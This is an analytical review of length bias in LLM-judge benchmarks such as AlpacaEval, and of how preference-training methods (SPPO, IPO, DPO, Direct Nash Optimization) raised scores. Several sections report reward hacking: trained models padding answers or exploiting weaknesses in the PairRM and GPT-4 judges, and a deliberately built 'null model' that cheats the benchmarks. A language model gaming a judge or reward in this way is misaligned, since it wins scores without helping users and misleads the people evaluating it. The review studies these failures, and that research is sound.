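Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove a general version of this result. If each answer has its own unknown quality and a fixed length, adding any multiple of length to the qualities and subtracting the same multiple from the judge's length bias leaves the probability of every verdict unchanged. Comparisons therefore reveal only the sum of quality and length bias. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, where a 26-fold increase in the number of comparisons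 added no information about how that sum divides between the two. Any apparent estimate of the bias comes from the analyst's prior assumptions.

AlpacaEval usually avoids the problem because it gives each model a single quality term instead of one for each answer. But the problem returns when a model's answers are all longer by a similar amount. The regression also penalizes large coefficients, and where the data are uninformative, this penalty pulls φ towards zero and leaves most of the length bonus in the score.

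D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect an error of this type in one of their own results. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on answers from a stronger model, and the fine-tuned model's answers grew by 1,883 characters on average. Its LC rate rose by 7.0 points, the second-largest gain among the 20 training runs they report. On MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers, it gained at most 2.5 and 5.1 points on two versions of the test. Another run gives stronger evidence of the error. Its answers grew by about 10,000 characters and its LC rate rose by 1.9 points, even though its best score on the June 2024 version of MixEval-Hard was 6.5 points below the starting model's.

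The error can also go the other way. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo answer the AlpacaEval prompts in five length ranges and compared the answers with the benchmark's baseline, which comes from the same model and averages 364 words. If the length instruction changed only the length, an ideal correction would give a win rate of about 50% in every range.

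| Requested length in words | Average length | Raw win rate | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The correction works well up to 800 words. In the last row, the raw win rate drops by 4 points and the length-controlled rate by 18. The longest answers may have been somewhat worse, as Hu and colleagues suggest, but a sudden 18-point drop looks more like a failed extrapolation.

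D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose prompting such a model for shorter or longer answers until their lengths overlap with those of the baseline's answers. That would supply the missing data, but the model may be worse at writing short answers on request than its ordinary answers suggest.

### Gaming the corrected score

Length control reduces the gain from padding, but a developer can still raise a model's score by choosing the right length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to obey word limits. Changing the limit in the prompt moved the same model's LC rate between 23% and 29%. At the best setting it scored about as well as Mistral Medium, a commercial model, whereas the original Llama model scored 22.9%. Changing an answer's length also changes its content, so some of the six-point difference may not be measurement error. But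 the range shows that a small LC gain can come from a change in typical length without any new ability.

The same paper argues that no statistical correction can fully solve the problem, because many prompts have no single right length. A request about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages. The paper instead proposes stating a length limit in each prompt and counting any longer answer as a loss. For 802 AlpacaEval prompts, the limit was the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49.3% of the time and won only 29.2% of comparisons. This method removes the incentive to pad, but it mixes the ability to answer well with the ability to follow a length limit, since an excellent answer that is one word too long automatically loses.

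A cruder attack exploits the regression itself. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Almost all the short answers lost, and the raw win rate was 3.7%. But because losing coincided almost perfectly with being short, the regression attributed the losses to length. It predicted that the model would do well at equal length, which gave an LC win rate of 25.9%.

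The penalty on φ is meant to prevent this by making the regression attribute poor results to the model term first. It brought the manipulated score down to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. A simpler correction, which averages the win rate on prompts where the model's answer is longer with the win rate where it is shorter, did far worse and gave the truncated answers a gain of 40.8 points. However, the penalty guards against truncation by limiting how much the regression attributes to length, which also benefits a model that is always verbose.

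Truncation is easy to spot, and no method in the self-play literature depends on it. Attacks unrelated to length are a more basic problem. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that a "null model", which gives the same irrelevant answer to every prompt, could reach an LC win rate of 86.5%, even though the answer was written without access to the benchmark's prompts. The null model also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, two other benchmarks with language-model judges.

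The regression can't detect this because any advantage that doesn't vary with length or prompt difficulty ends up in the model term, whether it comes from good answers or from a weakness in the judge. The result shows that a high LC rate doesn't guarantee useful answers. It doesn't show that ordinary preference training finds such answers, because the researchers designed theirs deliberately. The standard LC regression also doesn't correct for biases towards lists or a confident tone.

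### When length is worth having

The criticisms so far concern whether the correction removes enough. Hu and colleagues argue that it often removes too much. They propose that a judge's view of an answer's quality has two components:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

*Desirability* covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, measured by its conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt. On this view, longer answers win because they tend to contain more information.

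To test desirability, Hu and colleagues varied it while keeping information mass about the same. In one condition, they repeated GPT-4 Turbo's answer three times, which tripled its length without adding information. The win rate against the original fell below 50%, so the judge doesn't reward length as such. Answers that were illogical, biased or full of unrelated detail also lost. When the instructions changed the amount of information instead, detailed answers beat standard ones, which beat concise ones.

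A judge can ignore crude padding and still have a strong bias towards text that only looks substantive. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with the same factual content, but one answer in each pair also had authoritative-sounding clauses that added nothing. The model chose the embellished answer every time, although it marked down obvious filler. Entropy would count the added clauses as information because they are new text.

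Hu and colleagues also asked 25 people with expertise in language models to compare the answers. The table shows how GPT-4 Turbo did under three prompts, the third of which asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers. In the last two columns, the opponent is a GPT-4 Turbo answer of similar length.

| Prompt | People | Judge, raw | Judge, LC | People, matched length | Judge, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
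| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Hu and colleagues ran the same comparison for Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B. In all nine cases, the raw rate was closer to the human result than the LC rate was. The average gap was 3.9 points for the raw rate and 13.6 for the LC rate.

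The human raters saw the answers at their actual lengths, while the LC rate estimates what would happen at equal length, so the two should differ whenever length affects people's choices. That difference doesn't by itself make the raw rate better. For a model compared with itself, an LC rate near 50% is close to what the method should produce. However, the matched-length results in the table suggest that the third prompt improved the content somewhat and that the LC rate missed this.

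How bad such misses are depends on why people chose the longer answers. The correction discarded real quality if the extra detail helped them, but it removed a bias they share with the judge if they chose those answers only because they looked thorough. The study doesn't separate these explanations. Its results do show a limit of the 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena, which concerns the order of 38 models from many developers, whereas a claim about self-play compares one model before and after training. An LC rate can rank models well and still misjudge the size of an improvement.

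Hu and colleagues' own benchmark, AdapAlpaca, corrects for length before the judge compares the answers. It contains five sets of GPT-4 Turbo answers, one for each of the length ranges above, and pairs each test answer with a reference from the same range. As the table shows, the judge and the human raters then agree to within 1.2 points. For Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, the agreement is about as close.

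They used it to find out how much of the gain from ordinary DPO comes from length. They tested Tülu 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose answers became 39% to 45% longer with DPO.

| Size of Tülu 2 | AlpacaEval, before and after DPO | AdapAlpaca, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.6% → 8.3% | 5.8% → 9.0% |
| 13B | 4.4% → 10.8% | 8.1% → 13.2% |
| 70B | 7.3% → 15.7% | 10.9% → 17.9% |

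In percentage points, between 68% and 84% of the gain remained when lengths matched. This overstates the share, because a given improvement adds more points against AdapAlpaca's shorter and easier references. In log-odds, which largely avoid this problem, between 53% and 67% remained. By both measures, DPO made the models better at satisfying the judge at equal length, but a substantial part of the total gain came from length.

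Matching answers with references of similar length also has weaknesses. GPT-4 Turbo had to write the references to specified lengths, and a reference stretched to 900 words may be easy to beat. Matching gives no credit for choosing a suitable length, since a rambling answer is compared with a reference that is just as long. GPT-4 Turbo also made all these judgments, so it was comparing answers with its own writing.

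Correcting for length can help or hurt, depending on how closely length tracks quality. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, correction improved the ranking when the correlation was low and worsened it above a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. Real data showed the same pattern. LLMBar includes pairs in which the worse answer is superficially more attractive. On one set of these pairs, correcting for length and format raised the judge's agreement with human labels from 58% to 86%. On a collection of machine-written summaries in which people tended to rate the longer ones higher, correction reduced the share of the best summaries that the method identified from 52% to 43%.

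The LLMBar correction has an advantage over AlpacaEval's because it was fitted to human labels. Xu and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to decide whether to correct at all. Another solution is to measure the bias directly by showing the judge terse and wordy versions of the same content. AlpacaEval does neither, so its users have to assume that the effect of length is mostly bias. For self-play, that assumption is easier to defend when the preference oracle has a known length bias, because training then favors longer answers whether or not they add content.

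A length correction that works on average can still fail within individual prompts. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined reward models used to choose the best of 64 answers to a prompt. A global adjustment can remove the overall correlation between reward and length while the reward still favors long or short answers among the 64. The paper draws a parallel with the LC rate, which is useful for leaderboards but describes a model's average behavior. Self-play learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so a length preference among those answers can affect training even when the overall correlation is zero.

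### AlpacaEval in 2026

AlpacaEval's judge and baseline date from November 2023 and are far behind today's leading models, but researchers who develop preference-training methods for small open models still use the benchmark widely. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (June 2026) and *LSC-DPO* (October 2026) both use the LC rate as their primary metric. One reason for the benchmark's appeal, according to *AdaDPO* (2026), is that Arena-Hard has no length-controlled score, which makes it hard to tell better answers from longer ones.

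The choice of metric can decide which method looks better. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an LC rate of 49.0% for its method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against 48.2% for DPO. On the raw rate, DPO, whose answers were about 10% longer, leads by 47.5% to 44.8%. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) suggests that a length penalty explains why a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences, which wrote about 200 characters more per answer, did worse than expected on AlpacaEval. However, the LC rate removes the regression's estimate of the advantage due to length, rather than applying a fixed penalty, and that estimate may be too high or too low.

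Results on AlpacaEval don't always carry over to other tests. *LSC-DPO* retested Llama-3-8B models trained with various preference methods on two versions of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. All of them scored below the supervised model they started from, in contrast to their results on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. The paper then kept AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, which favor such methods, as its main evaluations. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found that training moved AlpacaEval scores about ten times as much as scores on its other benchmarks, enough to dominate the average. This could be because AlpacaEval measures user preferences, which preference training targets, or because it is unusually easy to exploit.

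A newer judge might reduce the need for correction. Xu and colleagues found a strong preference for embellished answers in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini, and very little in GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.8, although they tested the strongest models on only a few sets of answers. But changing the judge doesn't remove the length problem altogether. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had three recent models judge AlpacaEval answers. All three gave Qwen3-235B a higher raw win rate than Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter. After an adjustment for length, which of the two ranked higher depended on the judge and the adjustment method. Qwen3-Next-80B, however, beat the larger Qwen3-235B with all three judges, with or without the adjustment.

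Changing the judge also makes scores incomparable with earlier ones. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (November 2026), which studies Direct Nash Optimization, used GPT-4o as its judge and warns that its raw and LC win rates can't be compared with those in other papers. The 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena doesn't apply either, because Dubois and colleagues measured it with the original judge and baseline.

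The study also warns that AlpacaEval's standard error for the LC win rate measures only how closely the regression fits and leaves out the uncertainty from testing on a limited sample of prompts. In this study, the reported standard error was at most 0.26 points for the LC rate and at most 1.9 for the raw rate. For comparison, 805 win-or-lose verdicts at a true win rate of 50% have a sampling error of about 1.8 points. A one-point LC gain can therefore look like four standard errors when it is well within the range of chance.

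## How much of SPPO's gain survives length control?

Most of SPPO's gain survives AlpacaEval's own length correction. Over three rounds, the length-controlled gain was 70% as large as the raw gain for Mistral-7B and 92% as large for Llama-3-8B. Other results in the SPPO paper are more informative about judge bias. Wu and colleagues scored the same models with GPT-4 and with PairRM, the preference oracle, and by the last round the two judges ranked different training methods first.

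### How SPPO trains a model

Wu and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and about 60,000 prompts from the public UltraFeedback collection, split into three parts, one per round. For each prompt, the current policy wrote five answers. PairRM compared them two at a time and returned a score s for each pair, where σ(s) is the probability that the first answer is better. These scores need not be consistent across three answers, so PairRM can represent cyclic preferences.

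An answer's win share covers all five answers and counts its match against itself as 50%. An answer that beats the other four with probabilities of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% has a win share of 70%. Training keeps only the answers with the highest and lowest average PairRM scores, and for each of them it lowers a squared loss:

loss = ( log[new π(y)/old π(y)] − η × [win share of y − 1/2] )²

With η at 1,000, the target is for this answer to become e²⁰⁰ times as probable, which training can't approach. Wu and colleagues used a low learning rate and kept the checkpoint saved after the first pass over each round's 20,000 prompts. In practice, the targets mainly set the direction and strength of the update.

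The 1/2 in the loss comes from an approximation. An exact update would subtract a normalizing constant that keeps the probabilities adding up to one, but Wu and colleagues replace this constant with η/2. That value is correct if both answers in every comparison are equally likely to win. If the answers have a strict order, the constant is close to η, and the exact update would make even an answer with a 90% win share less probable. Wu and colleagues chose η/2 partly because they expect human preferences to be inconsistent.

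The main baselines differ from SPPO only in the loss. One is iterative DPO. The other repeats identity preference optimization (IPO), a 2023 method that aims for a fixed gap between winner and loser. Let a be the winner's log-probability ratio divided by η, and b the loser's. When the judge is certain of the winner, the losses for one pair are:

- DPO: −log σ(a − b)
- IPO: (a − b − 1)²
- SPPO: (a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)²

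DPO and IPO depend only on the gap a − b, so both answers can become less probable as long as the losing answer's probability falls further. SPPO sets a separate target for each answer, so the winning answer's probability is supposed to rise. Wu and colleagues also tested a public model that the company Snorkel had trained from the same Mistral model with three rounds of DPO and PairRM.

### The scores

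A later version of the paper adds Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates in percent and average answer lengths in characters.

| | Mistral raw | Mistral LC | Mistral length | Llama raw | Llama LC | Llama length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 14.72 | 17.11 | 1,676 | 22.57 | 22.92 | 1,899 |
| Round 1 | 23.51 | 24.79 | 1,855 | 31.74 | 31.73 | 1,962 |
| Round 2 | 27.62 | 26.89 | 2,019 | 35.98 | 35.15 | 2,021 |
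| Round 3 | 31.02 | 28.53 | 2,163 | 39.85 | 38.77 | 2,066 |

The project's code page, from the GitHub account uclaml, also lists Gemma-2-9B, which started at 35.62 raw and 45.08 LC and ended at 47.74 and 53.27. The total gains in percentage points are:

| Model | Raw gain | LC gain | LC gain relative to raw | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 16.30 | 11.42 | 70% | +29% |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.28 | 15.85 | 92% | +9% |
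| Gemma-2-9B | 12.12 | 8.19 | 68% | +8% from round 1 to round 3 |

The Gemma lengths come from the Hugging Face model card *Gemma 2 9B It SPPO Iter2*, which doesn't list a length for the starting model. A percentage point represents a different change in odds at different win rates, but measuring the gains in log-odds barely changes the ratios, which become 69%, 92% and 65%.

Mistral's gains depended more on length in the later rounds. Its length-controlled (LC) gain was 87% of the raw gain in round one but only 50% over the next two rounds. The first round accounts for two thirds of Mistral's total LC gain. For Llama, the LC gain was 87% of the raw gain in the later rounds.

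A variant of SPPO provides evidence that doesn't rely on the regression. It still samples five answers and keeps the best and worst, but estimates each one's win share from those two alone. Between its first and third rounds, the raw rate rose from 23.53% to 28.22% and the LC rate from 23.85% to 28.26%, while the average length went from 1,948 to 1,961 characters. Both rates therefore improved by more than four points with almost no change in average length, although the model may have learned to write more on some prompts and less on others.

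Standard SPPO's answers are 202 characters longer than the variant's, and its raw rate is 2.80 points higher. Its final LC rate is only 0.27 points higher, so the extra length added almost nothing once GPT-4's judgments were adjusted for length. The winner's share can't exceed 75% in the variant, compared with 90% when all five answers count. The variant therefore pushes the model less strongly when PairRM is confident, which may be why its answers stayed shorter.

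### Why the difference is not the length share

Mistral's length-controlled gain is 4.88 points smaller than its raw gain, a reduction of 30%. That difference is the change in AlpacaEval's estimated length effect. The correction raised the starting model's score by 2.39 points, because its answers were shorter than the baseline's, and lowered the trained model's by 2.49. The difference would measure how much the added length raised the judge's score only if both estimates were exact, so it doesn't establish that length caused 30% of the raw gain.

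However, AlpacaEval estimates the length coefficient separately for each model, so the correction can differ between models for reasons other than length. Mistral after one round and Gemma after three wrote answers of similar length, 1,855 and 1,803 characters, but the correction added 1.28 points to Mistral's score and 5.53 to Gemma's. Gemma's higher win rate explains part of that gap, because the same shift in log-odds adds more points near 50%, but it doesn't explain the full fourfold difference.

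SPPO's true improvement is larger than the length-controlled gain if the length coefficient also captures the effect of useful content in longer responses. It is smaller if the regression misses some of the length effect, or if the judge rewards other surface features that SPPO learned.

The paper's sample answers show why length and content are hard to separate. One prompt gives a short history of a soap opera character, including which actors played him and when, and asks who he is. The starting model answers in about 70 words. After three rounds, the answer is about 160 words, and most of the added text is generic, such as a remark that one actor's portrayal brought new dimensions to the role. Another prompt asks for a number that labels a family relationship. The starting model never gives one. The round-three model's answer is longer and its explanation contradicts itself, but it eventually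 gives the correct number.

### PairRM and GPT-4 disagree about IPO

Wu and colleagues also had PairRM compare the trained models directly. The next table shows how often PairRM preferred each model to the starting model, along with each model's AlpacaEval results and accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math problems with known answers.

| Model | PairRM win rate over start | Raw | LC | Length | GSM8K |
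|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0 | 14.72 | 17.11 | 1,676 | 41.93 |
| DPO, round 1 | 63.3 | 20.44 | 23.81 | 1,723 | 40.33 |
| DPO, round 2 | 67.0 | 24.46 | 24.23 | 2,028 | 39.95 |
| DPO, round 3 | 75.0 | 23.39 | 22.30 | 2,189 | 32.30 |
| IPO, round 1 | 61.3 | 20.77 | 23.78 | 1,693 | 43.75 |
| IPO, round 2 | 70.7 | 23.38 | 21.08 | 2,660 | 39.20 |
| IPO, round 3 | 80.9 | 22.47 | 20.06 | 2,760 | 37.45 |
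| SPPO, round 1 | 65.1 | 23.51 | 24.79 | 1,855 | 43.82 |
| SPPO, round 2 | 72.2 | 27.62 | 26.89 | 2,019 | 44.35 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 78.1 | 31.02 | 28.53 | 2,163 | 42.68 |
| Snorkel's DPO | 75.8 | 30.22 | 26.39 | 2,736 | 36.77 |

PairRM prefers IPO's third round to SPPO's 55.2% of the time, and it also prefers IPO's third round to every other model in the table. Its preferences among these eleven models contain no cycles, although PairRM can represent them. In a game restricted to these models, the Nash policy under PairRM would therefore always use IPO's third round.

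When GPT-4 is the judge, however, IPO's last round scores 8.5 points below SPPO's on both the raw and the LC rate. IPO's LC rate fell in each round after the first, even though PairRM preferred each new version to the one before. The padded-answer example showed the same pattern of progress under the oracle and decline under another judge, but here it occurs in real language models.

The disagreement is awkward for the theory behind SPPO. Wu and colleagues say that IPO can also reach the Nash equilibrium when repeated in rounds, and IPO's last round did better than SPPO's on the training objective, which is to win under the oracle. SPPO looks better only because GPT-4 and the math test measure something else.

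The paper is also inconsistent about IPO. Its text gives an LC rate of 25.45% and an average length of 2,654 characters, but neither number appears in its table, where IPO's best LC rate is 23.78%, from round one. The later version repeats the mismatch. SPPO leads either way, but if a model with 2,654-character answers did score 25.45%, IPO's LC rate would have risen from round one instead of falling as its answers grew longer.

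### Did IPO exploit a length bias?

Wu and colleagues believe that IPO exploited PairRM's preference for longer answers, while SPPO benefited from stronger regularization, which limits how far training moves the model. IPO's answers did grow by 57% in round two, just as its LC rate began to fall. There is good evidence that IPO exploited some weakness in PairRM, but it is less clear that the weakness was length.

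Wu and colleagues had the starting model, with no further training, write 16 answers to each prompt and kept the one PairRM ranked highest. The LC rate rose from 17.11% to 22.45%, nearly half of SPPO's total LC gain, while the average length fell from 1,676 to 1,529 characters. This is one reason to doubt that PairRM has a strong general preference for length, since it would then have selected longer answers. The same procedure shortened the Snorkel model's answers by 120 characters and lengthened SPPO's by 11 to 46, depending on the round.

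This doesn't rule out a length bias. PairRM may reject long, rambling failures and still favor the longer of two competent answers. Selection can also pick only from what the model already writes, whereas training can produce unusually long answers that wouldn't appear in any set of 16 samples. PairRM may overrate those answers.

Length explains the comparisons between trained models less well. IPO's answers grew by 967 characters in round two and only 100 in round three, yet PairRM preferred the new version more often in round three (65.6% of the time, up from 61.3%). IPO's last round and the Snorkel model write answers of nearly equal length (2,760 and 2,736 characters), but PairRM prefers IPO 57.2% of the time, while GPT-4 gives the Snorkel model a raw win rate almost 8 points higher. IPO must therefore have learned something besides length that PairRM overrates.

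PairRM may not have scored most of the text added as IPO's average answer grew from 1,693 to 2,660 characters. PromptLayer's directory entry *PairRM* gives a limit of 412 tokens per answer, or roughly 1,650 characters of English, and longer answers may be cut off there. PairRM could still have given higher scores to openings that lead to long answers. The growth could also be a side effect of the IPO loss, which lets the winner's own probability drift. Some answers were shorter than the average and had room to grow within the limit.

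PairRM has other weaknesses to exploit. *RewardBench* (2024) tested it on difficult comparisons between chat answers, and it picked the right answer 52.2% of the time, barely above chance. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 75.4%. On two of LLMBar's sets of misleading pairs, PairRM scored only 42.5% and 31.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 53.0% and 80.4%. PairRM can therefore prefer answers that look good but don't follow the instructions, and a stronger judge often catches these. *S-SPPO*, a 2026 variant of SPPO, addresses another fault, which is that the judge can confidently prefer one of two answers that mean the same thing.

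The claim about regularization remains largely untested. SPPO had a lower KL divergence from the starting model than Snorkel's DPO did and a higher LC rate, which fits the claim. But the paper has no experiment that changes only the regularization and checks whether PairRM's errors then matter less. IPO's loss also has a finite target, so the lack of a limit can't explain what went wrong with IPO.

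Wu and colleagues' tuning may have contributed. For every method, they chose the hyperparameters with the highest PairRM win rate on held-out prompts. They didn't use GPT-4's verdicts for this, which makes SPPO's AlpacaEval gain more credible. But held-out prompts don't protect against a faulty judge, and this rule favors the settings that best exploit PairRM. After one round, IPO's LC rate was only a point below SPPO's. If Wu and colleagues had used human labels instead, they might have chosen gentler settings for IPO and ended up with a smaller gap.

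Length doesn't explain SPPO's lead over DPO either. Their third-round answers differ by only 26 characters on average, yet SPPO's raw rate is 7.6 points higher. Some of this lead may come from how DPO was trained. Snorkel's version of DPO, which used the same oracle and starting model, beat Wu and colleagues' version by 6.8 points on the raw rate. SPPO beat Snorkel's model by just 0.8 points raw and 2.1 points LC.

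### Did SPPO over-optimize PairRM?

The May 2024 version of the paper concluded that SPPO avoids "length bias" reward hacking, but the later version omits this claim. Both versions say that SPPO did not over-optimize PairRM, meaning that the model's PairRM score did not keep rising while its real quality fell. Their evidence is that picking the best of 16 answers with PairRM still raised the trained model's LC rate by 3.6 points, so PairRM's scores could still separate better answers from worse ones.

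This evidence is useful but doesn't distinguish the methods well. The same procedure helped the Snorkel model by nearly the same amount, even though that model's math accuracy had dropped by five points. The paper reports no such test for IPO's third round, the most suspicious case. GPT-4 also judged whether the selected answers were better, so the test would miss any error that PairRM and GPT-4 share.

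More encouragingly, SPPO's AlpacaEval scores rose in every round, unlike those of DPO and IPO. Lowering η from 1,000 to 100 also gave a similar final length-controlled win rate, even though the model stayed much closer to where it started. But GPT-4 was the only judge for both results.

Results on other benchmarks are mixed. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries, Mistral's score rose from 12.6 to 18.7, 20.4 and 23.3 over the three rounds, compared with 20.7 for the Snorkel model. These scores have no length correction, but the Snorkel model wrote longer answers and still scored lower than Mistral did after the third round, so length alone can't explain the ranking.

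On MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers to 80 two-turn conversations on a scale of 1 to 10. Over three rounds of SPPO, the model's score went from 7.51 to 7.21, 7.49 and then 7.59. The first round brought the biggest gain on AlpacaEval but the only drop on MT-Bench, which Wu and colleagues can't explain. They trust AlpacaEval more because it has ten times as many prompts and its LC rate correlates at 98% with human evaluation. The number of prompts is a fair point, and a net change of 0.08 on so few questions is weak evidence for or against a gain. But the correlation applies to rankings of different models, not to one model's gain from training.

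Six academic tests don't use a judge. Five are multiple choice, and the sixth is GSM8K, where SPPO's Mistral model rose from 41.93% to 44.35% by round two and then fell to 42.68%. The test has about 1,300 problems, so the net gain of 0.75 points is well within sampling error. On the same test, DPO lost 9.6 points over three rounds and IPO lost 4.5, so SPPO avoided a decline that occurred with the other methods. Length is again a poor guide to these results, because DPO lost more than IPO despite much shorter answers.

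The average over all six tests rose by 0.66 points for Mistral and 1.92 for Llama. Much of this came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the two models gained 3.1 and 6.4 points. Without it, the average gain is 0.17 points for Mistral and 1.02 for Llama. Mistral's average peaked in round two, while its scores from both PairRM and GPT-4 still rose in round three. Wu and colleagues suggest an "alignment tax", meaning that training on preferences can reduce a model's general ability. Llama's GSM8K accuracy fell by about one point over the three rounds, while its LC win rate rose by almost 16.

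## What happened to length and scores in Direct Nash Optimization?

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) increased average answer length by 69% to 446% in its four main published runs, compared with 29% for SPPO's Mistral model. Win rates rose substantially in all four runs. In the longest run, most of the rise came after answers had stopped growing, which counts against length as the main explanation. However, AlpacaEval's length correction behaves oddly on answers this long, and in some comparisons that correction accounts for most of the reported effect.

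### From the proof to the working algorithm

Rosset and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, started from Orca-2.5, a version of Mistral-7B that had been through one pass of supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They split the UltraFeedback prompts into three parts, one per round. Each round has four steps:

1. The policy writes five answers to each prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo supplies a sixth, the "teacher" answer.
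2. GPT-4 Turbo reads all six side by side and rates each one on a six-point scale.
3. Any answer rated 5 or 6 can be a winner. It forms a training pair with each answer rated at least two points lower, or one point lower if the winner came from the policy.
4. The policy trains on these pairs with the DPO loss, along with a sample of pairs from earlier rounds.

The rubric's third through sixth points require an answer that doesn't ramble, avoids excess wordiness, has a succinct style, and is concise with nothing unnecessary. In principle, the oracle should therefore penalize padding. GPT-4 Turbo is the oracle, and it also writes the teacher answers and later serves as AlpacaEval's judge and baseline.

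The convergence guarantee applies to the exact version of Direct Nash Optimization, not to the version that uses the DPO loss. In the exact version, the training target for a pair depends on the difference between the two answers' win shares against the current policy. If the shares are 90% and 20%, the target is σ(0.7), or 67%. The DPO loss sets the target to 100% for every pair. Rosset and colleagues note that multiplying the win shares and the coefficient in the loss by the same constant leaves the ideal update unchanged. With a constant of 5, the target becomes σ(3.5), or 97%, which is close to DPO's 100%. The approximation is worse when the win shares are close, so they keep only pairs with a large gap in ratings.

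A gap in ratings isn't the same as a gap in win shares, though. Ratings also give each answer a single number, so the six answers to a prompt can't form a cycle, even if GPT-4 Turbo's pairwise preferences would. The proof concerns an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds, whereas the practical version keeps the single policy that does best on validation data.

In a talk about the method, Rosset said that theory guarantees steady progress towards the Nash equilibrium. The paper gives a weaker guarantee, that each exact update beats the previous policy. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, updates can cycle from C to B to A and back to C, with each new policy beating the last but never getting closer to the equilibrium.

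### The three-round run

The table shows the results on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench. "Offline DPO" trains on UltraFeedback's existing answers instead of newly generated ones. "DNO-Restrictive" uses only pairs in which the teacher's answer won.

| | Raw | LC | Length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.99 | 10.76 | 1,174 | 6.88 |
| Two more passes of supervised training | 8.17 | 15.90 | 1,058 | 7.13 |
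| Offline DPO | 18.22 | 19.49 | 1,884 | 7.38 |
| DNO-Restrictive, round 3 | 19.21 | 21.61 | 1,795 | 7.46 |
| DNO, round 3 | 24.97 | 22.59 | 2,228 | 7.48 |

DNO gained 18.0 points on the raw win rate and 11.8 on the length-controlled win rate. The length-controlled gain is 66% of the raw gain in percentage points and 59% in log-odds. These shares are somewhat smaller than those for SPPO's Mistral model.

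The choice of starting point makes the LC gain look larger. Two more passes over the original supervised data, with no preference training, added 5.1 LC points and made answers 10% shorter. DNO scores 6.7 LC points higher than that model. DNO might also have ended higher if it had started from that model, but nobody tested this.

Length control also weakens one of the paper's main conclusions. Rosset and colleagues argue that the policy must be able to learn from cases where its own answer beats the teacher's. DNO-Restrictive, which leaves out such pairs, scores 5.8 points lower on the raw win rate but only 1.0 point lower on the LC rate, a difference well within sampling error. Its answers are also 433 characters shorter.

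### The length spike

Length jumped much more during training than the final figure of 2,228 characters shows. The next table describes the policy's answers to the training prompts and gives GPT-4 Turbo's average ratings of them.

| Policy | Average words | Rating of policy's answers | Rating of teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 162 | 3.46 | 4.99 |
| After round 1 | 671 | 4.61 | 4.62 |
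| After round 2 | 361 | 5.25 | 4.59 |

Answers became four times as long after one round. Rosset and colleagues call the spike "wasted computation optimizing towards a spurious signal" and say they wish they could control it better. They note that many researchers regard such growth as a form of reward hacking.

One sample prompt in Direct Nash Optimization asks when the Earth will run out of fresh water. The starting model answers in about 90 words. After one round of training, the answer is roughly 500 words long and includes two separate conclusions, a reference list and four disclaimers, including one that the question might be about the whole planet. By round three, the answer is under 200 words and reads normally.

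The rubric didn't prevent the spike in length. GPT-4 Turbo rated the 671-word answers more than a point higher than the original 162-word ones, despite its instructions on conciseness. But the longer answers may also have been better in other ways, and in the next round ratings rose again while length fell by almost half. This suggests that GPT-4 Turbo penalized some of the padding, or at least that answers could get high ratings without it.

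The spike in length also seems to have done little for the benchmark score. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* gives approximate raw win rates for DNO of 10% after round one and 21% after round two. The win rate rose by about three points as length quadrupled, then by about eleven as responses got shorter.

### Six rounds with ten times the data

A larger run used about 600,000 prompts from several public collections, divided over six rounds, and started from the same model.

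| Round | Raw | LC | Length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.99 | 10.76 | 1,174 | 6.88 |
| 1 | 10.67 | 8.96 | 2,795 | 6.53 |
| 2 | 16.94 | 14.61 | 2,782 | 7.42 |
| 3 | 26.74 | 21.81 | 2,539 | 7.21 |
| 4 | 29.08 | 22.93 | 3,033 | 7.24 |
| 5 | 34.98 | 32.06 | 2,856 | 6.75 |
| 6 | 34.38 | 33.05 | 2,683 | 6.97 |

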